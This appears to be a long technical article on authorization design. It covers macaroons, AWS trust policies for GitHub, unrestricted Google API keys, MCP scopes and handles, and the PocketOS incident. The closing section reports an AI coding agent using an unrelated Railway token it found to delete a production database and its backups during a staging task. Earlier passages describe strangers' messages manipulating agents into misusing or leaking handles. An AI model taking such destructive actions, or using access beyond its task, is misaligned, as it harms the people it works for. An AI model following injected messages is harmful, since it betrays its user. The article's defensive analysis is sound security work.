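Someone who holds the token in the third row can make the one in the fourth without contacting the service. They compute HMAC(S₂, "time is before 3 pm today"), replace S₂ with the result and send the new token to a colleague. When the colleague presents it, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the last value with the signature. It then tests every caveat against the request.

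The colleague can't remove the time limit, because a token without it needs the signature S₂, which can't be computed from S₃. Removing the limit on blocks would mean rebuilding the chain from S₀, which the colleague doesn't have either. If the colleague edits a caveat's text, the signature the service recomputes won't match the token's. These checks restrain only people who receive the narrowed token, since whoever made it still has the broader one.

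The verification procedure in the paper collects the caveats that are true of the request and requires each caveat in the token to be among them. It therefore fails closed on a misspelt or unknown caveat by refusing the request, but it doesn't detect a caveat that somebody forgot to write.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. In the paper's example, a forum lets only a user called Bob read a block. The forum picks a fresh key and sends it to a login service with the condition "user is bob". The login service encrypts both so that only it can read them, and returns the result. The forum puts this in a caveat, along with a second copy of the key that the storage service can decrypt. Bob's browser sends the caveat to the login service, which checks that he is logged in and issues a second macaroon whose chain starts from the fresh key. The storage service verifies both macaroons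 without needing to know who Bob is, and refuses the request if the second is missing.

### Biscuit's checks and policies

Verifying a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can create macaroons with any caveats, so only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this limit in return for speed. On their test server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while creating one public-key signature with RSA took 458.

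In Biscuit, a later format, the issuer instead signs with a private key, and any service with the matching public key can verify the token, as Hackage's *Auth Biscuit* explains. A token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first block, which also contains a public key for verifying the next one. The token carries the matching private key, so its holder can sign another block, include a new public key in it, and pass on only the newest private key. A recipient would need the older private key to strip the last block, but the holder has removed that key from the token.

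Blocks contain facts, such as the user's name, and checks, which restrict what the token can do. The issuer's block states the token's basic rights. In the version that Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* (2021) describes, later blocks may not add facts that state rights, because that would increase the token's rights.

The service then makes its decision in two stages. According to the Biscuit specification, every check in the token and in the service's own rules must succeed. The service also tries, in order, a list of policies that begin with "allow if" or "deny if". The first policy that matches decides the result, and if none matches, the request fails. Because checks only add restrictions, an empty list of checks passes, but an empty list of policies refuses every request. A token can't supply its own policies, so its holder can't get around the second stage.

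This makes access control depend heavily on the service's policies. The tutorial's blog engine has a single policy, which allows any request whose token belongs to user_1234. The policy doesn't restrict the article or the operation, so a token that belongs to that user and contains no checks would authorize every request.

### A role that trusts GitHub

GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub, runs jobs such as tests and deployments on the code in a repository. A job that deploys a website may need access to a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Companies used to store a permanent AWS key at GitHub for this. Since 2021, GitHub has been able to give each job a short-lived signed token that records where the job comes from. The company's AWS account can contain roles, which are sets of permissions that approved outsiders can take on. If the job satisfies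 a role's trust policy, AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials.

A simplified trust policy might look like this:

```
Effect:     Allow
Principal:  GitHub's token service
Action:     take on this role
Condition:
    aud equals  sts.amazonaws.com
    sub equals  repo:example-org/website:ref:refs/heads/main
```

The statement as a whole grants access to the role, and no GitHub job can use the role without it. The lines under "Condition" restrict that access, and all of them must hold. The aud line checks the token's audience, which is the service GitHub issued the token for and the only one that should accept it. Any GitHub customer's job can request a token for AWS, so this line doesn't distinguish between customers. Only the sub (subject) line names the repository and branch.

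| Condition on the subject | Jobs that can take on the role |
|---|---|
| equals repo:example-org/website:ref:refs/heads/main | those on one branch of one repository |
| matches repo:example-org/website:* | all those in the repository |
| matches repo:example-org/* | all those in the organisation |
| matches repo:example-org* | also those in any other organisation whose name begins with "example-org" |
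| matches * | all those on GitHub |
| absent | all those on GitHub |

In the bottom row, an outsider's job presents a genuine token that names the outsider's own repository. AWS accepts it because the policy doesn't check that name. The job then acts in the company's account with the role's permissions, which are often extensive because deployment requires them. The fourth row differs from the third by one slash. *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (Insomni'hack, 2024), a conference slide deck, shows the same mistake with the name of the security company Datadog.

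Several research groups found such roles in 2023, according to Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*. For Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023), researchers collected the identifiers of more than 500 roles in more than 275 AWS accounts from public GitHub workflow files. They then tried to assume each role from their own repository, and succeeded with "a number of" them. They don't report how many, so the study can't show how common the mistake was. The researchers partly blame unofficial guides with insecure examples, since the official instructions from GitHub and AWS did include the condition.

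Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* describes finding vulnerable roles in several organisations within hours, including roles that AWS used for its own repositories.

In one of Datadog's cases, a UK government role reached AWS without the subject condition its engineers had written. They had written the subject and audience conditions in Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud accounts from a written description, as separate blocks with the same label. Terraform's language keeps only the last block with a repeated label, so AWS received only the audience condition. The role could read and change every repository in the account's AWS code store, including copies of private ones.

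The government team fixed the policy within 26 hours of Datadog's report and found no exploitation in its logs. The store held only backups, so an intruder couldn't have changed government websites directly, but the team acknowledged that restoring from a tampered backup might have changed them. The copying job worked as before because Terraform had dropped a restriction. If Terraform had dropped a grant instead, the job would probably have failed on its first run.

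### What Amazon changed

According to Datadog Security Labs, AWS began blocking new roles with this fault in June 2025. A trust policy for GitHub must now have a condition on the subject, and the condition's value can't be null or only wildcard characters, according to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*. If a policy fails this test, AWS rejects it with an error.

As AWS describes it, the test rules out the bottom two rows of the table. It doesn't check whether the account's owner controls the organisation named in the value, so the pattern with the missing slash would apparently pass.

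The setup form on AWS's website requires the user to name a GitHub organisation and doesn't accept a wildcard there. The repository and branch are optional, and the form fills in an asterisk for each one left blank. Someone who wants to set up one repository but skips the optional fields lets every repository in the organisation use the role, including those that colleagues create later.

AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists 17 outside services with similar requirements. AWS calls them shared because all of a service's customers get tokens from the same issuer, and only a field inside the token distinguishes one customer from another. A private issuer serves one organisation, so naming it in the policy already excludes everyone else. Since 2022, companies on GitHub's enterprise plan have been able to get their own issuer address. A role that trusts only that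 address refuses outsiders' jobs even if its author forgets the subject condition, because the restriction is now in a required field of the policy.

AWS applies these requirements when somebody creates or edits a trust policy, so an older GitHub role without the condition keeps working. For HCP Terraform, a hosted version of Terraform, AWS also refuses requests to use a role whose policy lacks the subject condition.

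In February 2026, AWS announced that trust policies could test more of the fields in GitHub's tokens (AWS, 2026). Jones, in *AWS STS Finally Lets You Write Trust Policies That Actually Mean Something*, points out that one of these is a permanent repository number. The subject contains names, so if somebody deletes a repository and another person creates one with the same name, the new repository will match a condition on the name but not one on the number. AWS still requires a condition on the subject.

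### Permissions that grow after someone grants them

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, also puts a restriction inside a grant. A rule in a Kubernetes role lists the permitted actions, the kinds of object they apply to and, optionally, the names of particular objects. If the list of names is empty, the rule applies to every object of those kinds, whereas an empty list of actions would permit nothing.

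Suppose a rule permits reading Kubernetes secrets (stored passwords and keys), and its list of names contains only web-certificate. A program with this role can read one secret. If an administrator deletes that name, perhaps because the certificate is no longer in use, and leaves the list empty, the program can read all 40 secrets in its part of the system. When colleagues add 20 more the next month, it can read all 60 without any further change to the rule.

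The set of actions can grow in the same way. Birgisson and colleagues consider a read-only storage service that later adds an operation for deleting data. Macaroons issued when reading was the only operation might not restrict the operation, so they would now permit deletion. They suggest that the service refuse deletion by default and authorise it only in new macaroons, but consider it more principled for each macaroon to state the version of the service for which it is valid.

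A caveat's wording also determines whether it permits operations added later. In the earlier storage example, "operation is read" still permits only reading after the service adds deletion. The caveat "operation is not write" would have had the same effect when it was written, but would permit deletion later.

### Google's unrestricted keys

In February 2026, the security company Truffle Security reported a case of this growth that affected thousands of websites. Google Cloud customers group their work into projects and enable services, called APIs, for each project. A program identifies its project to these services with an API key. Google had told developers for years that these keys were not secrets, and its Google Maps instructions had them paste the key into a public web page. By default, a new key was "Unrestricted", so it worked for every API enabled in the project.

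Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when a developer enabled the API for Gemini, Google's AI model, every unrestricted key in the project also worked for Gemini, including keys already on public pages. Google didn't warn the keys' owners. Anyone who copied such a key could run up charges on the project's account and read files its owner had uploaded to Gemini.

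| Project | Key restricted to Maps | Unrestricted key |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Maps enabled | Maps | Maps |
| 2025, Maps and Gemini enabled | Maps | Maps and Gemini |
| Since June 19, 2026, both still enabled | Maps | Maps |

The evidence for the central claim is strong. Truffle Security searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. One had been on a Google product's page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and the researchers used it to retrieve a list of Gemini models. Google at first classified the behaviour as intended, but reclassified it as a bug after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites.

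The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that another company, Quokka, found over 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but this count doesn't show how many worked for Gemini. Customers themselves reported the losses. In a forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop describes a key made for Maps in 2021. He enabled Gemini in late 2025 to build a small internal tool. He says he was charged $7,500 within an hour on June 10, 2026, with another $6,500 pending.

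Google's initial answer was defensible on a literal reading, since "Unrestricted" means every enabled API and the settings page displayed a warning. But neither person involved decided to put a Gemini credential on a public page. The developer who left the setting alone in 2021 was choosing among the APIs that existed then, and the person who enabled Gemini four years later may not have known the key existed.

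Google has since changed how it creates keys and which ones it accepts. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* says the company's cloud console no longer lets anyone create a completely unrestricted key. Keys from AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, work only for Gemini by default. On May 7, 2026, the Gemini API began blocking unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time. On June 19, nine days after the tyre shop's charges, it stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, as Google (2026) announced.

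Google's documentation also set September 2026 as the date for Gemini to reject all keys of the older type, including restricted ones. Each replacement key is tied to an account with its own permissions. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes the core problem as solved. That seems right for the Gemini API, but the change applies only there, so an old unrestricted key could presumably still gain access to another API that a project's owner enables later.

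### Why anyone uses restrictions

The main argument against using grants throughout to avoid these failures is that they make delegation harder. In the macaroon paper, the forum has access to blocks 100 to 500 and wants to let one user read block 235. It could pass every request through its own servers, which adds delay, or ask the storage service for a new token each time, which works only while that service is available. With a macaroon, the forum can add a few caveats and give the result to the user.

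The forum also doesn't have to understand the token it started with, because another caveat can only reduce what the earlier ones permit. If the token were a list of grants, the forum would have to work out what each grant covers, write a smaller list and get the issuer to sign it. It could instead attach the smaller list to the original and have the service require a match in both, but the smaller list would then act as a restriction, as a caveat does. Any token that people can safely narrow without its issuer needs a part that works this way.

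Narrowing a macaroon also takes little enough computation to do for a single request. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a browser could make each login cookie it sends valid for only one network address and a few seconds, so a stolen copy would be of little use. Madden (2024), in slides also called *Macaroons*, shows that the fields of ordinary access tokens, such as audience, expiry time and OAuth scope (a label for the kinds of action a token permits), can serve as caveats. His reasons against using macaroons are mostly practical. Macaroons have no formal standard, and few people like the library that most projects copy.

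### Making a restriction compulsory

A service can keep these advantages without accepting an empty list. The three repairs in the cases above differ in how they treat existing permissions.

| Repair | Example | Effect on existing permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to create a permission that lacks the restriction | AWS's test for GitHub trust policies | none until somebody edits them |
| Issue tokens that are already narrow | Gemini keys from AI Studio | none |
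| Refuse requests that rely on a permission without the restriction | Gemini's refusal of unrestricted keys | they stop working |

The storage service could apply the last repair by requiring every token to contain at least one caveat about the block, one about the operation and one about the time. A token with no caveats would then permit nothing. Of the four tokens in the earlier example, the service would accept only the one with all three. But a caveat such as "block is between 1 and 1,000" would satisfy the rule and exclude nothing, much as a pattern with a missing slash can pass AWS's check.

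Issuing narrow tokens deals with this better because the service sets the limits itself. The macaroon format lets a service put conditions in the identifier, which starts the chain, so every version of the token includes them. If the identifier contains "read block 235", the token is a capability for that block. Holders can add caveats to narrow it further, but even without caveats it covers only that block. Services can go further and issue a token for a single tool call by an AI agent.

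Refusing old permissions breaks some software that people rely on. Google announced dates in advance but still had to tell customers to replace keys in working programs. AWS could treat old GitHub roles as it treats those for HCP Terraform, but that would stop deployments at every company whose role lacks the condition.

Until then, the owners of old roles have to find the fault themselves. Datadog Security Labs recommends that they search AWS's logs for jobs from GitHub organisations they don't own. This finds a faulty role only after an outsider has used it. A free tool from Rezonate, another security company, checks the account's roles directly, so it can find a faulty one that nobody has abused yet.

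## The Model Context Protocol: omitted scopes, named resources and handles

The scopes on an access token are a list of grants, so a token with an empty list should permit nothing. But a program that requests a token may not be told which scopes it needs. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules that lets AI agents use outside tools and data, such a program should request every scope that the tool server advertises.

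### The parties to a request

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise one file, plan.txt, from a company's file store. The company runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "read file" and "delete file". The assistant's application contains an MCP client, which sends the model's tool calls to that server. A real deployment may have several clients and servers from different organisations, with databases and other services behind them (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

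For servers on the web, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. OAuth has four roles:

| OAuth role | In the example | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | the user | approves or refuses access |
| Client | the AI application | requests a token and sends it with each request |
| Authorization server | the company's login service | asks for the user's approval and issues the token |
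| Resource server | the MCP server | checks the token and runs the tool |

The token has a scope, such as files:read, and an audience, here the MCP server. Neither identifies plan.txt, so the MCP server must still check whether this user may read that file. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the July 28, 2026 revision, describes how a client gets a token. The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects the request and returns a challenge, a reply that links to details of its authorization server and may list the scopes the request needs. The client then opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and receives a token if the user approves.

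### When a client names no scope

OAuth's base standard, RFC 6749, lets a client omit the scope from its request. The authorization server must then either use a predefined default or refuse the request. The bug-tracker entry *Behavior if scope parameter is omitted from authorization request* quotes this rule. The server should document its default, but the rule doesn't limit how broad that default can be.

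While the standard was a draft, Andrew Arnott asked whether the default scope could be the maximum allowed by the user's grant. Justin (2012), in *Clarification on section 3.3*, replied that the authorization server decides the scope even when the client requests a different one.

Products handle omitted scopes differently. Connect2id's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes* says the company's server gives some kinds of client all the scopes registered for them. In a bug report about another product, anoopgarlapati (2021) described receiving a token with no scopes at all, and called this "neither useful nor the expected behavior" for many authorization servers. The maintainers declined to change this behavior, which fails closed even though the token may be useless.

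RFC 6749 treats an empty value as an omitted one, so a client can't ask for a token with no scopes by sending an empty list. The authorization server may grant its default scopes instead. Windows, by contrast, distinguishes an empty access list from a missing one.

### Two scopes and forty

An MCP client should request the scopes in the challenge. If the challenge contains none, the client should request all the scopes the server advertises. It should omit the scope only if the server advertises no list of scopes, in which case the authorization server makes the choice.

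Suppose reading plan.txt needs only files:read. One server advertises two scopes, files:read and files:write. Another advertises forty, including ones for deleting files, managing users and changing billing details.

| What the server provides | Request to the server with two scopes | Request to the server with forty |
|---|---|---|
| A challenge that names files:read | 1 scope | 1 scope |
| A challenge without scopes, and an advertised list | 2 scopes | 40 scopes |
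| Neither | no scope, so a default or a refusal | no scope, so a default or a refusal |

In the middle row, the client requests one unnecessary scope from the first server and 39 from the second. Both servers' developers left out a field that MCP doesn't require, although the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of the previous November already recommended it to keep clients from requesting excessive permissions.

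A client's developer may know that it needs fewer scopes than the server lists, but the protocol's software libraries have made it hard to request only those. *Add ScopeSelectorDelegate to enhance OAuth options for scope filtering* (halllo, 2026) describes a client that needs one scope from a server that lists ten. The C# library had a scope setting that its documentation described as an override, but the library used it only when the server provided no scopes. A developer could therefore set it to one scope, and the client would still request all ten. The TypeScript and Python libraries handled their scope settings the same way.

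The proposed change lets the developer filter the server's list. But if the filter removes every scope, the library omits the scope from the request, and the authorization server may apply its default. A developer who filters out all ten scopes could therefore get a more powerful token than one who keeps a single scope.

### The case for requesting everything

The protocol's security guidance justifies requesting the full list on the ground that MCP clients are general-purpose programs that "typically lack domain-specific knowledge" of which scopes a task requires. It leaves the decision to the authorization server, which may grant only some of the scopes, and to the user, who can refuse. The advertised list should also contain only the scopes the MCP server needs for basic functions, and clients can request more later.

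However, the same guidance warns server developers against advertising every possible scope, returning the whole list in every challenge or using wildcard scopes such as "*" and "full-access". It describes a stolen token that covers all files, databases and administrative functions because the server advertised every scope and the client requested them all, as the protocol recommends when the challenge specifies no scopes.

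The defence works for the server with two scopes, since a user can understand both. For the server with forty, the user is probably no better than the client at choosing which scopes to grant. Unless the approval page lets the user select individual scopes, they must approve all forty or do without the summary. The guidance lists users declining long requests as one of the risks.

A safer approach would be to start with few scopes and add others when a tool needs them. MCP supports this through step-up authorization. If a token lacks a necessary scope, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve a new token. *OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes library code that lets developers declare each tool's scopes and checks them before the tool runs.

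A server that omits scopes from its first challenge may also omit them later, leaving the client unable to continue. Requesting the full list of scopes keeps such servers working but gives the client a broad token. Requiring the scope field in every challenge would be better, though it would break servers that don't supply it.

Step-up authorization also makes tokens broader over time. The client should combine the newly required scopes with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The procedure has no step for dropping a scope when a task ends, so an agent that deletes a file on Monday can end up reading files on Tuesday with a token that still permits deletion.

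### Naming the target server

A scope such as `data:read` doesn't identify the service that holds the data. The standard *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, therefore defines an optional field, `resource`, for the address of the service where the client will use the token. If a client omits the field, the authorization server may use a default, issue a token for no particular service or refuse the request.

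MCP requires the client to name the MCP server in the `resource` field both when it asks for the user's approval and when it requests the token, even if the authorization server doesn't support the field. The MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it.

If a client requests several scopes and several services, the token covers every scope at every service, so forty scopes at five services make 200 combinations. Campbell and colleagues recommend naming only one service per token, because any service that receives a shared token can use it at the others. For a server shared by several customers, they also recommend including the part of the address that identifies the customer.

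### A token without an audience

Suppose one authorization server issues tokens for both the company's payroll server and a notes server run by an outside supplier. Both servers use the scope data:read. A user's client sends its token to the notes server, and a dishonest employee of the supplier copies it.

| Audience in the copied token | Payroll server checks the audience | Payroll server doesn't check |
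|---|---|---|
| Notes server | refuses | returns the user's payroll data |
| None | refuses | returns the user's payroll data |

The payroll server in the right-hand column receives a genuine token with the right scope. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject a token that doesn't list that server as an audience, unless the server can verify in another way that the token was intended for it. A missing audience therefore fails closed if developers follow the rule. They may be tempted to ignore it, because a strict MCP server may have to refuse every token if the authorization server never sets an audience.

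The client can't easily detect the problem either. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) describes an attack on a client that finds its servers at runtime. A malicious tool server directs the client to an authorization server that the user already trusts. The client correctly names the tool server in the `resource` parameter, but the authorization server ignores the parameter and issues a token based on scopes alone. The client then sends the token to the malicious server, whose operator can use it at other services that trust the same authorization server and accept those scopes.

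OAuth's standard reply doesn't identify the service a token is for, and clients aren't supposed to interpret the token. McGuinness and colleagues propose adding the service's address to the reply so the client can compare it with the address it requested. Under their proposal, an authorization server that accepts none of the requested services must return an error and may not substitute a default. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard, and MCP doesn't require it.

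### Tokens for a second service

The MCP server in the first example might keep its files with a cloud storage company. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to that company, a practice known as token passthrough. The server must instead obtain a separate token issued for the storage service.

Forwarding the token would confuse the storage company's records about who made each request, and the company might wrongly assume that the MCP server had checked the token. If the MCP server forwarded tokens without checking them, somebody with a stolen token could also reach the files through the server.

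The ban on forwarding tokens is compatible with Hardy's repair for the compiler, which used authority supplied by the user, because Hardy's user supplied a capability to only one file. A forwarded token would let the MCP server use all the token's scopes at the storage service. A holder can narrow a macaroon directly, but must return to the authorization server to narrow an ordinary OAuth token. The separate token also has a drawback, since it gives the MCP server its own authority over many users' files and the server must choose the right user for each request.

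The security guidance describes a related confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers use one identity at an outside service for all their clients. If the outside service has saved a user's approval of this identity, it may not ask again when a different client connects through the same MCP server. The saved approval doesn't specify a client, so in effect it covers all of them, including malicious ones that register later. The MCP server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client before contacting the outside service.

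### Other missing fields

MCP's designers chose different responses for different missing values:

| Missing value | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Scopes in the first challenge | the client requests all advertised scopes |
| Audience in a token | the server refuses it, unless it can verify the recipient another way |
| Details of the authorization server's support for PKCE | the client stops |
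| Name of the authorization server in its reply, after it promised to include it | the client rejects the reply |
| The same name, without such a promise | the client continues |

PKCE checks that the program collecting a token is the one that started the login. The name in the last two rows helps the client detect a reply from the wrong authorization server. In the last row, the client continues because some authorization servers don't send the name yet. The protocol's developers expect to require the name in a future revision and encourage authorization servers to start sending it now.

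### Local servers and ambient credentials

An MCP server can also run on the user's computer, where the AI application starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. MCP makes authorization optional, and these local servers should take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The client doesn't select scopes or ask the user to approve a token, and the server has no token audience to check.

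A local server therefore has ambient authority. It can do whatever its credentials permit and whatever the user can ordinarily do on the computer. The security guidance recommends warning users about this and running local servers in a sandbox. A sandbox can restrict access to local files, but it doesn't limit what a key for a remote service permits, such as the Railway token that an AI agent used to delete PocketOS's production database.

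### From sessions to handles

A tool call with the right scope and audience must still identify the object it concerns. Before the July revision, an MCP server could keep a shopping basket for each session (a series of requests linked by an identifier). A call to add an item didn't name the basket, because the server resolved it implicitly through the session.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argues that server developers couldn't rely on session state because applications started sessions at different times. ChatGPT started one for every tool call, most desktop applications started one when they launched, and web applications typically started one when a page loaded. A shopping basket stored in a session could therefore disappear between two calls or persist across unrelated conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that instructions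 in one conversation could influence another through such shared state.

The July revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server can now offer a tool that creates a basket and returns a handle, such as bsk_a1b2c3, which the model includes in later calls. An agent can create two baskets, or give several helper agents the same basket but separate browser windows. Few servers needed to change how they stored data. In Alexander's automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% didn't use the session identifier and 2.5% stored application data under it.

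Alexander recommends failing closed when a handle is missing. For example, a tool that queries a database should require the handle of an open connection and return an error without one. He also prefers to create a workspace and assign it to a named group of machines in a single call, so that the workspace never exists with the group field blank. The protocol doesn't enforce these recommendations, because it treats a handle as ordinary text. A developer could still make a basket's handle optional and use the most recent basket when the model omits it.

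### Whether possession is enough

Under MCP's rules, a server that uses authorization must not treat possession of a handle as authentication (proof of who is making the request). Capability designs are consistent with this rule, because a capability doesn't prove its holder's identity. The Android services that Khinda examined wrongly treated a PendingIntent as proof of identity. The dispute is about whether somebody who has the handle may use the object, which is a question of authorization.

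Alexander's position is that "possession is not authorization" when a server can identify its users. It should check the handle together with the user's token on every call. The security guidance suggests storing each object under both the user's identity and the handle, so that nobody else's request can find it. In a capability design, by contrast, an unguessable handle would itself carry the right to use the object. Suppose Alice has a handle for a draft contract:

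| Request to use the contract | Handle bound to Alice | Possession confers authority |
|---|---|---|
| Bob finds the handle in a chat log | refused | allowed |
| Alice gives Bob the handle so that he can help | refused | allowed |
| Bob's message persuades Alice's agent to use the handle | allowed | allowed, but Bob could already use it himself |

The first row gives the main reason to bind handles to users. Alexander expects handles to turn up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions that one agent gives another. He compares them to Google Docs addresses, which can appear in a browser's history without giving access, because Google checks who is requesting the document. Sessions in the protocol's Python library used to have the weakness that binding prevents. The library found a session by its identifier without checking that the same user had created it, so another logged-in user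 could take over the session if the identifier leaked.

The second row shows a drawback of binding. One of Alexander's arguments for handles is that Alice could share her work with a colleague, Bob. Storing the contract under her identity alone would prevent this, so the server would need an access control list for the contract. With a capability, Alice only needs to give Bob the handle.

In the third row, binding doesn't protect Alice from her own agent's mistakes. If Bob supplies Alice's handle and her agent uses it with her token, the agent becomes a confused deputy. The check passes because the token and the handle both belong to Alice. This gap is serious because AI agents often read messages and web pages written by strangers.

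A server without logins can't bind a handle to anyone, so the handle has to work as a capability. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. With a million live handles of that length, a random guess has about a 3 in 10³³ chance of matching one. One of his suggested formats, a version 4 UUID, has only 122 random bits, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

Servers with logins can also make handles unguessable, as the security guidance recommends. Bob then has to learn a handle before he can name the contract in a message to Alice's agent, and he can't use the handle from his own account. Using both protections is better than using either alone, but the agent remains exposed if a handle leaks. Alexander suggests that servers may also offer a tool that lists the objects a model has created, in case the model loses track of them. Bob could then avoid needing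 a handle by sending a message that persuades the agent to use that tool.

### Secrets that a language model can read

In the discussion Karp started, Rice raised a different doubt about using capabilities with AI. A program that sends capabilities as ordinary data has to use "password capabilities", secret strings that give authority to anyone who presents them. Designers usually put an interface around these strings so that people don't have to handle them directly. Rice wasn't sure this would work when the user is an AI. Karp replied that his scheme for sharing /data didn't depend on the type of capability and that he hadn't meant it to be about language models, which left Rice's doubt unanswered.

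A Unix file descriptor's number does not give another program access to the file, but an MCP server returns a handle as text, which the model reads and repeats in its next call. If possessing the handle is enough to use the object, anyone who persuades the model to email them the handle can use it too.

Alexander responds to worries about models carrying handles mainly by saying that current models reliably copy file paths, web addresses and similar identifiers. He says they may occasionally get one wrong or lose it when an application shortens a long conversation. A mistake in a long random handle will almost certainly produce an error, but a mistake in a sequential number, such as 1042 for 1041, may select another object. A model that copies a secret perfectly may still reveal it, so binding handles to users is the safer choice for now on servers with logins.

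An application could instead keep the secret handles itself, show the model labels such as "document 1" and "document 2", and substitute the real handles when it sends a call. At present the application can't reliably tell which strings are handles, because the protocol doesn't mark them. Alexander leaves marking them to a later proposal. Labels would keep the secrets out of the conversation, but they would be easy to guess. A stranger could send a message asking for "document 2", and the agent would be in the same position as Hardy's compiler when a user typed the name of the billing file.

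## PocketOS: an AI agent and a token that covered everything

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The deletion request contained the exact identifier of a storage volume and a valid token. The founder had made that token to manage web addresses, but it permitted any operation he could perform himself, on everything in his hosting account.

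### The deletion and who describes it

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the day after the incident. PocketOS ran its software on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. The agent needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the production data and the volume's backups.

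In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request and says the token was on the user's own machine. Cursor appears not to have published an account, so what is known about its safeguards comes from other people's readings of its documentation.

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. Crane treats the reply as a confession. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objects that a language model can't explain its own reasoning, and can list the rules it broke because they are in the text it is working from. The objection is sound regarding the cause of the deletion, since the model could have written much the same reply whatever the cause. But the point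 about shared identifiers is plausible when compared with Railway's documentation.

### What the token permitted

Crane writes that Railway doesn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root". The Daily WTF's author went through the process of creating one and found that its scope depends on where the user creates it. Even the narrowest kind, he reports, can do anything in one environment. Railway's *Public API*, the current documentation, mostly supports him:

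| Token | How the user creates it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Account | in account settings, selecting "No workspace" | everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace | in account settings, selecting a workspace | everything in that workspace |
| Project | in the project's settings | one environment of one project |

An earlier version of the page, Railway's *Public API Reference*, already described tokens for a whole account and for a single environment. Neither version mentions a way to limit these tokens by type of operation.

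According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS token was an account token. Crane was therefore right about the reach of his own token and about the missing limit on operations, but wrong that Railway had nothing narrower. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, though. To manage the web addresses of production services, he would presumably have needed a project token for the production environment, and 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can delete volumes, so Railway would have accepted the same request. Railway should have refused the request if it came with a staging token, but that token couldn't have managed production addresses.

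A user could take the label "No workspace" to mean that a token reaches no workspace, when it reaches all of them. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to too much access. Customers had been confused about tokens before. One, pascal, assumed that project tokens didn't work with Railway's API (the interface programs use to send it commands), partly because the command-line tool has a separate setting for each kind of token. In jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, the answer to a failed request was to replace a workspace token with an account token. Three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) described customers who copied a token into another company's product and had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

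Project tokens can also be too narrow for ordinary work. 0xsikipon found that they can't rename a volume, because the request identifies the volume but not its environment, so Railway has nothing to compare with the token's limit. The check fails closed, and Railway refuses the request. To rename the volume, the customer has to use a workspace or account token, which can do far more damage.

### One identifier, perhaps two environments

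The agent's deletion request didn't specify an environment either. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. A deletion request specifies the volume and permanently removes all its data.

The volume may have had instances in both staging and production, in which case one request removed both, or the agent may have picked the identifier of a volume that existed only in production. The public accounts don't show which happened.

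A volume can easily end up in several environments, because Railway puts it in all of them if the request to create it omits the environment field. If the field is null, Railway puts the volume in none. A customer quotes the API's description of this rule in mattijsdp's *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*. Railway had changed the rule so that an omitted field also meant none, and one of its developers explained that the old behaviour caused "unsafe edge-cases". However, a tool that connects Terraform to Railway relied on the old rule, since Railway created services in every environment in the same way, and Railway restored it. Nobody has said whether PocketOS created its volume by omitting the field.

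### No delay, and backups that went too

In August 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period for restoring deleted volumes (Railway, 2025). It applied to deletions made through the company's website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

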